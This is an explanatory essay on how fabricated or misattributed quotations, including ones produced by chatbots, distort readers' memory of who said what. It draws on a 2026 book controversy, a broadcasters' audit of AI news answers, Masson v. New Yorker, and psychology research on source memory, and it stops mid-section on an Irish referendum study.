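# How fabricated quotations attributed to real people distort memory of who said what

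## What a fabricated quotation is and how memory keeps track of speakers

A fabricated quotation is a statement presented as a real person's own words that the person never said or wrote. Reporters, hoaxers and propagandists have invented quotations, and chatbots now do so without being asked. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can present false content as fact, an error that researchers call a hallucination. Fabricated quotations wrong the person misquoted, and they can also distort readers' memories. Someone who reads an invented line attributed to a politician may forget which website it came from and, some months later, be sure that the politician said it. A false attribution is a belief or memory that somebody said something they did not say.

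Psychologists have seldom tested directly for false attributions of quotations. They have more often measured related things, such as whether people believe a claim or remember an event that never happened, so it matters what each experiment measured.

A case from May 2026 is a simple example of a fabricated quotation. In a chapter about AI lies in his book *The Future of Truth*, Steven Rosenbaum credited the technology journalist Kara Swisher with a passage that begins "The most sophisticated AI language model is like a mirror". Swisher told The New York Times that she "never said that", according to the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times story, *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up by AI* (2026). Rosenbaum had used ChatGPT and Claude in research, writing and editing. He took responsibility for the passage and the other faulty quotations the Times found.

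### Four kinds of faulty quotation

The passage attributed to Swisher is entirely invented. Rosenbaum also printed two lines supposedly from a book by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, one of them "Emotions aren't just reactions to truth". Barrett replied that the lines were not in her book and were also wrong, since in her view emotions are not reactions at all. A reader who knew her work might have caught that, but most readers had no way to. Chatbots make the same error when they answer questions about the news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, includes examples drawn from more than 3,000 answers checked by staff of 22 public broadcasters and similar organisations. In one, the AI search assistant Perplexity explained a strike by Birmingham's refuse workers with one quotation attributed to the Unite union and another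 to the city council. Neither was in the articles it cited, and one appeared under the heading "Key quotes".

An altered quotation changes the wording of something the person did say. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as speaking of a "stupid trade war", but his words were "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and the Canadian journalist who checked the answer suspected that the error came from those reports.

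Real words can also be attributed to the wrong speaker. Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, called her country's minerals deal with the United States "balanced and fair", but ChatGPT attributed the phrase to President Volodymyr Zelensky, although the article it cited named the right person. This kind of error is hard to catch because anyone who searches for the words will find that they are genuine. Rosenbaum made a milder error in his book. He quoted the data journalism professor Meredith Broussard accurately and named her as the speaker, but cited one of her books for something she had said in a radio interview.

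The last kind is a paraphrase inside quotation marks. A writer or a model summarises someone's position and presents the summary as speech, so there may be no single statement behind it. Rosenbaum quoted the philosopher Lee McIntyre on people who use falsehood "not to misinform, but to displace truth as a societal value". McIntyre did not recognise the phrase, but he thought the idea fitted his work well enough and told the Times that one might say it about him "without the quotation marks".

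### What a writer promises by using quotation marks

McIntyre's remark raises the question of how much quotation marks matter, which the U.S. Supreme Court considered in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991). The plaintiff was Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst who had lost his post at the Sigmund Freud Archives after turning against Freud's theories. The journalist Janet Malcolm interviewed him at length and in 1983 published a long article whose quotations made him seem vain and reckless. Masson sued for libel over six passages, none of which appeared in identical form on more than 40 hours of tape. Malcolm said she had typed up notes of some unrecorded conversations, but at that stage of the case the judges had to assume that Masson was telling the truth.

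Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote the Court's opinion, began by noting that readers generally take quotation marks to mean that a passage reproduces the speaker's words verbatim. Quotation marks therefore lend a statement authority and let readers judge the speaker for themselves. A fabricated quotation can harm the speaker in two ways. It may assert something false about them, as when an official is quoted admitting to a conviction that never happened. Or the fact that they said it, or the way they said it, may suggest a trait they do not have. Swisher objected to her invented passage partly for the second reason, complaining that it made her sound as if she had "a stick up my butt". Kennedy also observed that people find a self-damaging statement easier to believe than criticism from somebody else, because speakers do not usually run themselves down without reason.

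Under American law, a public figure who sues for libel must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Masson argued that writers publish a knowing falsehood whenever they deliberately alter a quotation beyond correcting grammar and syntax. Kennedy rejected this rule because reporters who work from notes reconstruct speech all the time, and even a taped interview needs punctuation and trimming. He saw no workable way to separate tidying from other changes except by asking what a reasonable reader would take the words to mean. So a deliberate alteration counts as a knowing falsehood only if it results in "a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement".

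Kennedy also rejected the appeals court's rule favoring the publisher, which protected any altered quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker had said. He accepted that freedom for a writer who openly interprets an ambiguous source. But inside quotation marks the subject appears to speak for himself, and if journalists could put their own interpretations there, readers could not tell them from the subject's words.

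The Court then compared each passage with the tapes. Malcolm quoted Masson as saying that two senior colleagues, Kurt Eissler and Anna Freud, treated him "like an intellectual gigolo"; on tape he said they thought him "much too junior within the hierarchy of analysis" to be seen with. She also quoted him as saying of a rude last line in a lecture, "I don't know why I put it in", but on tape he said he put it in because it was true. The Court held that these differences were material, as were those in three other passages. In the sixth passage, Masson explained why he had chosen his middle name, Moussaieff. In print he said "it sounded better" and on tape he said he "just liked it", and the Court did not consider this difference material.

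Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Antonin Scalia, dissented on this point. White argued that quotation marks assert that the person spoke those words, so a writer who knows otherwise has published a known falsehood, whatever the damage. Under the majority's rule, he wrote, "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much". Masson eventually lost. *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, an entry in an online encyclopedia from Middle Tennessee State University, reports that the jury at a second trial found some of the statements false and one defamatory, but did not find the recklessness that libel requires.

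Newsroom standards are closer to White's position. The broadcasters' toolkit calls for the exact words in the same order. The technology site Ars Technica retracted an article containing quotations that an AI tool had made up, and its *Editor's Note* (2026) said that "Direct quotations must always reflect what a source actually said." All four kinds fail that standard. McIntyre's paraphrase probably passes Kennedy's test, because he accepted the idea as his, and Trudeau's "stupid trade war" could be argued either way.

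### How people work out where a memory came from

In *Source Monitoring*, the psychologists Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) proposed that people work out the origin of a memory when they remember it, from whatever the memory contains, rather than storing each remembered sentence with a label naming its speaker. Johnson and Mitchell describe how this happens in an encyclopedia article also called *Source Monitoring*.

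A person reading a quotation takes in many features at once, such as the words, the name beside them, the look of the page, and perhaps a flash of irritation. Some of these features enter memory, and some of those become bound to one another. Someone who reads inattentively, or who attends mainly to their own feelings, binds fewer. Later, a cue such as someone mentioning the politician at dinner brings back some of the features, perhaps many, perhaps only one or two.

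The person then compares the retrieved memory with what memories from different sources are usually like. Memories of things seen or heard tend to have more sensory detail and a stronger sense of place and time, while memories of imagined things tend to have more traces of the effort of imagining. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers a news story with sounds but no pictures, and so attributes it to the radio rather than television. These are only tendencies, since some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, and no single feature is enough to show where a memory came from.

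People also use plausibility to judge where a claim came from. In an example from *Source memory for advertisements*, someone may decide that they must have read a claim in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics, even if they don't remember the newspaper. This inference works well when the content matches its real source and goes wrong when it doesn't, as with a well-made fabricated quotation.

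Most of these judgements are quick. People slow down and look for more evidence when a mistake would have serious consequences. Johnson and Mitchell give the example of someone who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then rejects the memory on recalling that Frank was out of town that week. The same process produces both accurate and mistaken attributions, so a wrong answer can feel the same as a right one. Errors grow more common when the possible sources resemble each other, when time is short, or when the person accepts an answer on little evidence. People even supply wording themselves. After hearing that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher, they often remember hearing that he broke it.

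A printed quotation gives this process few details to use. Someone who watched a politician speak may remember a voice, a face and a room. Someone who read the line remembers words on a screen, which look much alike on careless and careful sites. A printed quotation also has two sources, the person named as its speaker and the page that carried it. A reader can remember the named speaker perfectly and still be wrong, because the name was false from the start. Remembering the page, or whatever reason there was to distrust it, protects the reader, but this memory is more fragile. Source memory, meaning memory for where or from whom one learned something, is generally harder than memory for the thing itself and suffers more from poor attention, as psychologists note in *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*.

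People forget the words of a quotation too. According to fuzzy-trace theory, which *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* summarises, people store an experience in two independent traces. A verbatim trace holds specifics, such as the red jacket a bank robber wore, while a gist trace holds the meaning, that somebody robbed a bank. Verbatim traces fade faster, so people rely more on gist as time passes. A reader of the Swisher passage would soon forget the mirror and the polish but remember something like "Kara Swisher thinks these models are empty".

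Applied to quotations, this fits Kennedy's test surprisingly well. Readers are likely to remember an alteration that changes a quotation's meaning, but will mostly forget one that doesn't, along with the rest of the wording. An experimenter who asks people to pick out the exact sentence is therefore measuring something different from one who asks what the politician thinks, and the two may well get opposite impressions of how much harm remains after a month.

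### Remembering, believing and finding familiar

A reader who says "yes, she said that" might be reporting a recollection, a belief, or only a feeling of having come across the words before. Researchers call that feeling familiarity, and it includes no detail of when or where the reader came across them.

Familiarity alone can make a claim seem truer, a tendency called the illusory truth effect. Mitchell, Sullivan and colleagues (2006), in *Misattribution Errors in Alzheimer's Disease*, presented obscure trivia statements to 16 people with mild Alzheimer's disease and 16 healthy people of the same age, and five minutes later asked which statements were true. The healthy group judged 77% of the statements they had already met to be true, against 43% of new ones. In another task, each statement came with the cue "true" or "false". The patients did about as well as the healthy group on statements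 cued true, but markedly worse on those cued false. They were also poor at remembering whether a man or a woman had read a statement aloud, scoring between 36% and 64%, where guessing gives 50%. Mitchell and colleagues infer that people need to recollect the context of a false statement to resist its familiarity. The experiment didn't involve quotations, so it applies to them only by analogy, but the analogy is close, because a reader who forgets that a site makes things up is like a patient who forgets that a statement was cued false.

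A false memory, the experience of recalling something that did not happen, also differs from a false belief, which is only thinking that it happened. Survey answers blur the two. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a systematic review, describes an experiment by Smeets and colleagues in which two-thirds of participants seemed to remember nonexistent film of the assassination of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. More detailed questions showed that in 80% of these cases the participants believed they had seen the film but did not recall seeing it. About one participant in eight therefore had an apparent false memory, while a cruder questionnaire would have reported two in three. To avoid this problem, *Debriefing works* recommends that researchers who study fake news ask participants whether they clearly remember seeing or hearing about an event or just believe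 that it happened.

In one influential model, people who remember an event also believe it happened, and people who believe it happened also find it plausible, but the reverse need not hold. *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* reports that ratings of plausibility, belief and memory for childhood events almost always fit this pattern. One exception is the psychologist Jean Piaget, who kept a vivid image of a kidnapper attacking him and his nanny long after he learned that the nanny had made the story up, a case retold in *Unringing the bell*. When other people contradict a memory, belief in it changes more easily than the recollection itself, according to *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust*.

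After a successful correction, then, a reader may still be able to recite a fabricated quotation but know that it is false. That reader has made no false attribution, but could make one later if they forgot that the quotation was false and still remembered the line.

### A worked example

Psychologists make the last point precise with mathematical models of source memory. *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations of Social Cooperation* applies a standard model to a game in which participants met cheaters and cooperators and later had to say which faces belonged to cheaters and which to cooperators. The model separates three probabilities that a raw score would combine: the probability that a participant recognises a face (D), the probability that they also remember whether a person they recognise cheated (d), and the probability that they guess "cheater" when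 they don't remember (g).

The same reasoning carries over to a quotation. Suppose a reader meets an invented line on an unreliable page, notices at the time that the page is unreliable, and some weeks later still recognises the line. With probability d the reader remembers that it came from that page and so does not credit the politician with it. Otherwise the reader guesses, and with probability g guesses that the politician said it. The chance of a false attribution is therefore

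(1 − d) × g.

The values below are illustrative and come from no experiment.

| | Page usually remembered (d = 0.7) | Page usually forgotten (d = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Line sounds like the politician (g = 0.8) | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |
| Line does not sound like the politician (g = 0.2) | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |

*Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?* concludes from earlier experiments that people's expectations seem to change how they guess and not how well they remember a source. Plausibility therefore belongs in g, the guessing parameter. When people cannot remember the source of an item, they also tend to guess in proportion to how often items of that type came from each source, so they can easily attribute a fabricated quotation to a politician with a long record of similar remarks. Laboratory studies have measured both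 kinds of guessing in detail.

One prediction is that plausible inventions do more harm. In the example, the plausible line produces four times as many false attributions as the implausible one at either level of memory. Research on false memory generally supports this prediction. *False memories in forensic psychology* explains that people tend to reject a blatant suggestion that they cannot fit to anything they know. Plausibility depends on the reader, so the lines invented for Barrett would have a low g among psychologists and a much higher one among everybody else. The inventions that reach print may also be more plausible than the average invention. Rosenbaum (2026) recalls in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* that five editorial rounds removed the obvious errors, but "Some of the errors that read cleanly survived."

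The other prediction is that the harm can grow over time without further exposure to the line. As d falls from 0.7 to 0.2, the plausible line gains 40 percentage points and the implausible one gains 10. Neither line's chance can exceed its own g, which it reaches when the reader has forgotten the page completely. This is related to the sleeper effect, in which a message from a distrusted source gains influence as people forget the source.

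Both predictions assume that the reader distrusted the page at first. A reader who believed it has no doubt to forget and will attribute the line to the politician from the first day, and a good memory only makes this error more likely. The error can grow over time only if readers also remember the line longer than the page. If they forget both at the same rate, D falls with d, and many of them will no longer remember a line to attribute to anyone.

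## Laboratory studies of remembering who said what

Psychologists can measure how often people remember a source and how they guess once they have forgotten it. In the oldest task of this kind, described in *Categorical and contextual bases of person memory and stereotyping*, Taylor, Fiske and colleagues (1978) asked people to match remarks to speakers. They suspected that listeners sort remarks by the speaker's race or sex and lose track of which individual spoke.

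### Confusing one speaker with another

In their first experiment, 21 White students at Harvard's summer school heard a 15-minute recording of six men planning publicity for a play. A photograph of each man appeared on the wall as he spoke. Three of the men were Black and three were White, and each made six suggestions. Afterwards the students received a list of all 36 suggestions and a sheet with the six photographs. They had to match every suggestion to a face, guessing when they didn't know.

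The average student attributed about 25 of the 36 suggestions to the wrong man, where pure guessing would give 30 errors. Students sometimes remembered that a Black man or a White man had made a suggestion without remembering which one. About 49% of the wrong answers named another man of the same race as the speaker, where chance would give 40%, since a wrong answer could name either of two other men of the same race or any of three men of the other race. To correct for this imbalance, Taylor and colleagues counted only two-thirds of the between-race errors, and found 12.4 errors within a race against 8.7 between races.

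The students seem to have done this without meaning to. Knowing in advance about the memory test, as half of them did, made no reliable difference, and only one student admitted to using race as a memory aid, with a long justification. The White students did not mix up the Black speakers more than the White ones, although Taylor and colleagues had expected them to. Imhoff and Flade note in *Closing a Conceptual Gap in Race Perception Research* that later studies with this task usually find the same thing, although White people do confuse Black faces more when the test uses only faces.

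The second experiment used 46 Harvard students, half of them women, and a discussion among three men and three women about raising voter turnout. The students again confused speakers of the same sex more than chance would predict, whether they heard 30 suggestions or 18. All six speakers made the same number of suggestions, but the students credited one woman, who stood out in her photograph, with 4.8 on average, and each of the others with 3.9 to 4.6. People may credit a celebrity with even more extra remarks than a conspicuous stranger, but the difference here was small and involved only one speaker.

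A fabricated quotation usually depends on its content fitting the supposed speaker, but the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of that fit. Taylor and colleagues checked whether students attributed stereotypically feminine suggestions, such as having candidates appear with their families, to the women. They found no sign of this, but the discussion contained too few such suggestions to settle the question.

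Listeners can also use a speaker's voice, which may matter more than the face, but readers of a printed quotation have neither. *Blinded by the accent!* reports two later experiments with the same task. People sorted speakers by accent about as strongly as by looks when they had only one of the two, and mainly by accent when they had both.

### Separating memory from guessing

A student who matches a suggestion to the right man may have remembered him, remembered only his race and guessed correctly among the three men of that race, or remembered nothing and guessed correctly among all six. In *Unraveling social categorization in the "Who said what?" paradigm*, Klauer and Wegener (1998) built a model that estimates separate probabilities for memory for the statement, memory for the person, memory for the category, and guessing.

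A simplified version is easy to work through by hand. Suppose that a student remembers the speaker with probability p. A student who has forgotten the speaker remembers his race with probability c and picks one of the three men of that race. A student who has forgotten the race as well picks any of the six. Someone who has forgotten the speaker then lands on the right race with probability c + (1 − c)/2, or (1 + c)/2, and having done so picks one of the two wrong men two times in three. So the expected share of each kind of error is

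same race: (1 − p)(1 + c)/3

other race: (1 − p)(1 − c)/2

In the experiment with the six men, the shares were about 34% and 36% of all suggestions. Solving the two equations gives p ≈ 0.12 and c ≈ 0.18. The students therefore remembered the speaker for about one suggestion in eight, or between four and five of the 36. They got nearly eleven right, so more than half of their correct answers were lucky guesses. The calculation is rough because it assumes that students recognised every suggestion and guessed the two races equally often, but it shows how much a raw score can overstate memory.

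People rarely guess at random when they can't remember who said something, because they have ideas about who would say what. *How We Remember Conversation* (Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin, 2018), a review of memory research for courts, cites an experiment in which people were more likely to attribute statements about the law to a lawyer than to a doctor.

### Labels that people forget in ten minutes

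People guess in the same way about where a claim appeared. Bell, Mieth and Buchner tested this in *Source memory for advertisements* with 122 students in Düsseldorf, using short claims about products with made-up brand names. They used an earlier group's ratings to choose some claims that people found believable ("Glucose tablets from Delklate performed very well in a standardized comparative test") and some that people did not ("Only the cornflakes from the brand Auve make breakfast irresistible").

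Each student read 80 claims, half of them believable. Each claim appeared under the label "Advertisement", on red, or "Foundation for Brand Testing", supposedly an independent institute, on blue. A computer assigned the labels at random, so believable and unbelievable claims were equally likely to be labelled as advertisements. The students rated how credible each claim was, given its content and its source. They then spent about ten minutes memorising strings of digits before taking an unexpected test, which mixed the 80 claims with 80 new ones. For each claim, they said whether they had seen it before and, if so, which label it had carried.

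The students recognised the claims well but did not remember the labels well. Bell and colleagues used a model like Klauer and Wegener's to estimate how often a student who recognised a claim also remembered its label. They then repeated the experiment with 111 students and added claims with no label.

| Claim and label | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Believable, "Advertisement" | 0.32 | 0.08 |
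| Believable, "Foundation for Brand Testing" | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Unbelievable, "Advertisement" | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Unbelievable, "Foundation for Brand Testing" | 0.32 | 0.14 |

The 0.02 estimate is imprecise, but no estimate in the table comes near the 0.7 expected of a reader who usually remembers the page, even though the students had seen the claims only ten minutes earlier. When they forgot a label, they guessed by content. In both experiments, they were much more likely to guess "Advertisement" for an unbelievable claim than for a believable one, although the labels were unrelated to believability.

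The label on a product claim corresponds to the page that carries a quotation, not to the speaker. By analogy, a reader who forgets that a believable quotation appeared on a disreputable site will tend to assume it came from a respectable source.

The students first rated believable claims from the testing foundation at 1.37 for credibility, on a scale from −3 to +3, and believable claims from advertisements at 0.66. Ten minutes later the ratings were 0.91 and 0.64. The gap had shrunk by more than half, but only because the foundation's claims lost credibility; the advertising claims gained none. The same happened in the second experiment, where students treated unlabelled claims much like advertisements. The experiments confirm that people forget a warning label quickly, but they don't show a sleeper effect. The students were sceptical of product claims from the start. A reader who has forgotten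 the page will presumably also fall back on a default attitude, but whether that is scepticism probably depends on the speaker and the subject.

People don't seem to take special care to remember which sources they distrust. Bell and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Nadarevic and Erdfelder, whose participants read statements from Hans, who always told the truth; Paul, who always lied; and Fritz, who told the truth half the time. Participants remembered Hans and Paul better than Fritz. A chatbot that usually quotes accurately but sometimes invents quotations is more like Fritz than Paul.

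### Remembering things that were only suggested

In all of these tests, people mixed up the sources of statements they had really read or heard. A more serious error is to remember witnessing something that another person mentioned. Maria Zaragoza and Sean Lane studied this error in five experiments published in 1994. Participants watched slides showing an event, and the experimenters then introduced details that were not in the slides. Finally, participants answered questions about where each detail had come from.

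The last step matters because many experiments on misleading information ask only whether a detail is true. A participant who answers "true" may know that the detail came from a later text and trust that text. Zaragoza and Lane's participants could say that a detail came from the text, but some still claimed to remember seeing what the experimenters had only suggested. The size of the effect varied between experiments, and Zaragoza and Lane concluded that suggestion does not inevitably cause such errors.

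For quotations, the equivalent would be someone who reads an invented line and later remembers hearing a politician say it on television. Zaragoza and Lane's results make that believable, but their experiments tested memory for things seen, not for speech.

Few experimenters have asked participants which person supplied a false detail. Dolgoarshinnaia and Martin-Luengo (2021), in *False Memories in Native and Foreign Languages*, asked this of 56 Russians who spoke good English. The participants watched a silent one-minute film of a real robbery from a car, did number puzzles for four minutes, and then read reports by two supposed witnesses, a Russian writing in Russian and an English friend writing in English. Each report contained five false details. After more puzzles, participants judged whether each detail on a list had appeared in the film, and then whether it had appeared in the Russian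 report, the English report or neither.

The language of a report did not affect how many false details people accepted as part of the film, but it did affect their attributions. People were more accurate about what the English witness had reported. When they gave the wrong source for a false detail, they tended to choose the Russian witness, who shared their language, over "neither". One experiment with two fictional witnesses is weak evidence, but such a preference would matter for fabricated quotations, where the right answer is that nobody said it.

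### How much of the wording survives

People forget most of a conversation quickly. In the studies that Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin reviewed, people recalled at most 20% of the ideas in a conversation after delays of a few minutes to a few weeks. In one experiment, 128 people talked for seven minutes and five minutes later recalled 10% on average, with individual scores ranging from 0% to 40%.

What people recall from a conversation is usually accurate, but less so for what the other person said. In a 1979 experiment by Ross and Sicoly, people recalled conversations three or four days later, and only 56% of the statements they attributed to their partner were accurate. The most common errors were wrongly attributing to their partner things they had read before the conversation or their own unspoken conclusions. Other researchers found far fewer errors, with Miller and colleagues reporting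 a rate of 7%.

People can misattribute statements even when they know the speaker well. In *The accuracy of mothers' memories of conversations with their preschool children*, Bruck, Ceci and Francoeur (1999) studied how well mothers recalled talks with their own children. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin note that the mothers were poor at remembering who had said what, and whether the child had volunteered something or only answered a prompt.

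Memory for exact words looks much better when people only have to recognise them. Listeners can often distinguish a sentence they heard in a conversation from a paraphrase of it. Bruck and colleagues describe an experiment by Kintsch and Bates in which students could still do this two and five days after a lecture, and did best with the lecturer's jokes and asides. Keenan, MacWhinney and Mayhew (1977) tested people on a discussion over lunch and found that they remembered the wording of jokes, insults and figures of speech best. The researchers described such remarks as high in "interactional content", meaning roughly that the words convey something about the relationship between speaker and listener as well as information.

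People usually remember the gist of a sentence longer than its wording, but there are exceptions, and psychologists still disagree about how large they are. On one long-standing view, people discard the exact form of a sentence once they have understood it. *Emotional Nuance Enhances Verbatim Retention of Written Materials* reports instead that people do retain some of the wording of written texts, partly because of emotional colouring.

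The exceptions are the kind of remark that makes a good fabricated quotation. Janet Malcolm's "intellectual gigolo" is both an insult and a figure of speech, while the taped remark about being too junior is neither. If Keenan and colleagues' finding holds for print, readers would remember the exact words of the invented line longer than those of the real one.

The White House tapes made it possible to check John Dean's memory of his Watergate conversations. Dean, who had been President Nixon's lawyer, told the Senate in June 1973 that Nixon had leaned over to an aide and said "a million dollars is no problem". The tapes showed that Nixon had said something close, "you could get a million dollars", and had added that he knew where the money could come from. Dean also got the date wrong. The psychologist Ulric Neisser compared two of Dean's accounts with the tapes and concluded that many details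 were wrong, often in ways that served Dean's own interest, but that the substance was right. A journalist who printed Dean's version in quotation marks would have altered the quotation, probably without materially changing its meaning.

### Direct quotation and reported speech

Anita Eerland and Rolf Zwaan have tested whether quoting a person directly, rather than reporting the remark in the writer's own words, changes what readers remember. In the earlier work, *The influence of direct and indirect speech on mental representations*, Eerland, Engelen and Zwaan (2013) found that readers remembered the exact wording of a sentence better when it appeared as direct speech. They did not find that direct speech made the scene, or the situation in which the characters were talking, easier to bring to mind, which one might expect if quotation worked by being vivid.

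In *The influence of direct and indirect speech on source memory*, Eerland and Zwaan (2018) ran four experiments with stories and found that readers remembered who said what better after indirect speech than after direct speech. At first, the advantage appeared only in remembering whether a man or a woman had spoken. When Eerland and Zwaan made the story's characters more distinct, readers were also better at naming the individual after indirect speech. In the one experiment that tested memory for the story's content, the form of speech made no difference.

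Eerland and Zwaan had predicted this, reasoning that a direct quotation draws attention to the words and an indirect report draws attention to the speaker. If the same is true of news, putting an invented line in quotation marks would help readers remember the line but make them somewhat worse at remembering who supposedly said it. A paraphrase that misrepresents a politician could then do more lasting harm than an invented quotation. But the speakers in these experiments were characters in a story, and readers who already know a politician may not need much help remembering the name.

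### Forgetting what came from a chatbot

Writers also forget where their own material came from, and those who use AI have one more source to keep track of. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked 184 adults in Britain and the United States to think of five brief ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then to write a sentence about each idea. Participants used a chatbot for half the ideas and half the sentences, in combinations that gave them its help with both steps for some ideas, one step for others, and neither for the rest. When they used the chatbot, they could only paste its text and delete parts of it.

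About a week later they saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 that they had never seen. They said whether they remembered working on each one and, if so, whether the idea had come from them alone or with AI support, and likewise the sentence. Overall they were right about the source of 66% of the ideas and 73% of the sentences. The average hides large differences. The estimates for ideas were:

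| Who produced the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% |
| With chatbot | With chatbot | 79% |
| Participant | With chatbot | 64% |
| With chatbot | Participant | 38% |

Participants who had written a sentence about the chatbot's idea correctly identified its source 38% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. They usually took the idea for their own.

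Guessing probably explains much of this. The test showed participants the sentence but not the original idea, so someone who had forgotten where the idea came from had only the sentence to judge by. If it sounded like their own writing, they would assume the idea was theirs. That assumption is correct whenever the idea and sentence have the same source, so the 92% and 79% probably overstate what people remembered.

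Participants also overrated themselves, by 12 percentage points for ideas and 6 for sentences. They claimed to have worked on 39% of the unseen sentences about their own problems, although the experimenters had put an unfamiliar name such as "AquaClean" in every one. They claimed only 18% of the unseen sentences about problems they had never worked on, so a familiar topic was enough to make a new sentence seem like an old one.

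Zindulka and colleagues did not ask about quotations, but writers who get a quotation from a chatbot and then write the paragraph around it themselves are in much the same position as the participants who did worst. Some weeks later, they might well believe they found the quotation in their own reading and see no reason to check it.

### From strangers to famous people

Most of the speakers in these experiments were strangers to the participants. Taylor and colleagues' students knew nothing about the six men except a face, a voice and a few suggestions about a play. Someone reading about a well-known politician knows the party, the manner and many earlier remarks. That should make the politician harder to confuse with someone else, but it also gives the reader much more to guess from, as with the lawyer and the doctor. Readers would probably misattribute a quotation to another politician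 from the same party more easily than to one from a different party, though none of these experimenters tested this.

Unlike fabricated quotations, the items in most of these tests had a real source, and people earned a point for naming it. A reader who remembered which senator's name appeared beside an invented quotation would earn that point too. Such a reader is protected only by remembering the page where the quotation appeared, so the advertising experiments are the most relevant of the group. They used short written statements with a label at the top, and their readers did not expect a test, which is close to how people meet quotations online. However, the claims concerned imaginary brands, and the readers were students in their twenties.

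The error rates in these studies don't transfer to life outside the laboratory. Taylor and colleagues made their students answer every question, which makes the rates too high, because people elsewhere can say that they don't remember who said something, and often do. Other features of the experiments make the rates too low. The students attended to a single recording or a few dozen claims in a quiet room, and most were tested within minutes, whereas someone following the news may read hundreds of statements in a week and see the same quotation many times. The longest delay before a test of source memory in these studies was a week, in the chatbot experiment, although one experiment with news stories has used a delay of five weeks. None of the experimenters tried to imitate the repetition, and none showed people an invented line from a politician they already knew and asked, some weeks later,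 whether the politician had said it.

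## False memories about real politicians and public figures

In *Politically Incorrect Memories*, Black, Frenda and colleagues (2018) showed people a mix of real and fabricated statements and asked whether they remembered them from the first 2016 debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. People who had already come across a fabricated statement were significantly more likely to falsely remember it. Conservatives seemed especially susceptible, which surprised the researchers.

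The team presented this work as a conference poster and doesn't seem to have published a full paper. The four-sentence abstract omits the number of participants, the size of the effect, the criteria for counting an answer as a memory, and the time between seeing a statement and answering questions about it. "Significantly" means only that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, so the increase may have been large or small.

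The design still suits the question better than those of the larger experiments below, because it compared people who had seen a fabricated statement with people who had not. Some people will say they remember any line that sounds like Trump, even one they have never seen, and the comparison separates those answers from the ones that exposure caused. People who had seen the line presumably recognised it and attributed it to the debate instead of the experiment, which is a source-monitoring error. The poster is therefore the closest thing to a direct demonstration that fabricated quotations cause false attributions, but it doesn't show how often they do.

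### What Slate's readers remembered

Two of the team, Steven Frenda and Eric Knowles, had earlier worked on a much larger experiment with invented events instead of invented statements. In *False memories of fabricated political events*, Frenda, Knowles and colleagues (2013) analysed responses from 5,269 readers to a survey that the online magazine Slate ran in May 2010. Slate told readers it wanted to know how their feelings about recent political moments had changed. Each reader saw four events, each with a photograph and a short caption. Three had happened, such as Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations about Iraqi weapons. The other was one of five invented events, four of which came with doctored photographs.

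After each event, readers chose one of four answers. Frenda and colleagues counted "I remember seeing this" and "I don't remember seeing it, but I remember it happening" as memories. The other two answers were "I don't remember it" and "I have a different memory of how it happened". Half the readers reported a memory of the invented event, and 27% of all readers said they remembered seeing it.

| Invented event | What really happened | Readers who remembered it |
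|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton airs, then withdraws, an advertisement linking Barack Obama to the pastor Jeremiah Wright | Clinton never aired one; the picture came from a Republican advertisement | 68% |
| Dick Cheney rebukes John Edwards, in their 2004 debate, for mentioning that Cheney's daughter is a lesbian | The moderator raised the subject, Edwards praised Cheney, and Cheney thanked him | 65% |
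| Obama shakes hands with Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad | There is no public record that they ever met | 47% |
| Senator Joseph Lieberman announces that he will vote to convict Bill Clinton of perjury | Lieberman voted "not guilty" | 40% |
| George W. Bush entertains a baseball star at his ranch while New Orleans floods | Bush was at the White House | 31% |

The Cheney caption comes closest to a fabricated quotation, since it misreports what two politicians said to each other. Frenda and colleagues regarded it more as a distortion of a real exchange than as an invention. One reader who claimed to remember the exchange wrote of Edwards, "I cringed a little when he brought it up". The two invented events that readers remembered most often also contained the most truth, which suggests that people may falsely remember altered quotations more easily than entirely invented ones. Five events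 are too few to be sure, and they also differed in date, fame and photograph.

Readers answered right after reading the caption, too soon to forget that Slate had just told them about the event, so they had to decide whether they had also known about it before. Apparently, the story fitted what many of them knew about the people involved, and they mistook that fit for a memory. In the formula (1 − d) × g, the survey is evidence only about g, the tendency to guess from plausibility, and not about d, a reader's memory of an unreliable page, because that memory takes time to fade.

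### Invented remarks before a referendum

On 25 May 2018, Ireland voted on whether to repeal its constitutional ban on abortion. In the week before, Murphy, Loftus and Grady gave 3,140 people four real stories about the campaign and two invented ones (*False Memories for Fake News During Ireland's Abortion Referendum*, 2019). In one invented story, a campaign had to destroy 25,000 posters because American lobbyists had paid for them. This story had two versions, one about each side.

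The other invented story was a fabricated quotation about a real trial in Northern Ireland, in which former rugby players were acquitted of sexual assault. In one version, an unnamed pro-life campaigner responded to the verdict by saying "clearly not all women can be trusted". In the other, a pro-choice campaigner compared the abortion ban to rape. Each participant saw the poster story about one side and the quotation from the other.

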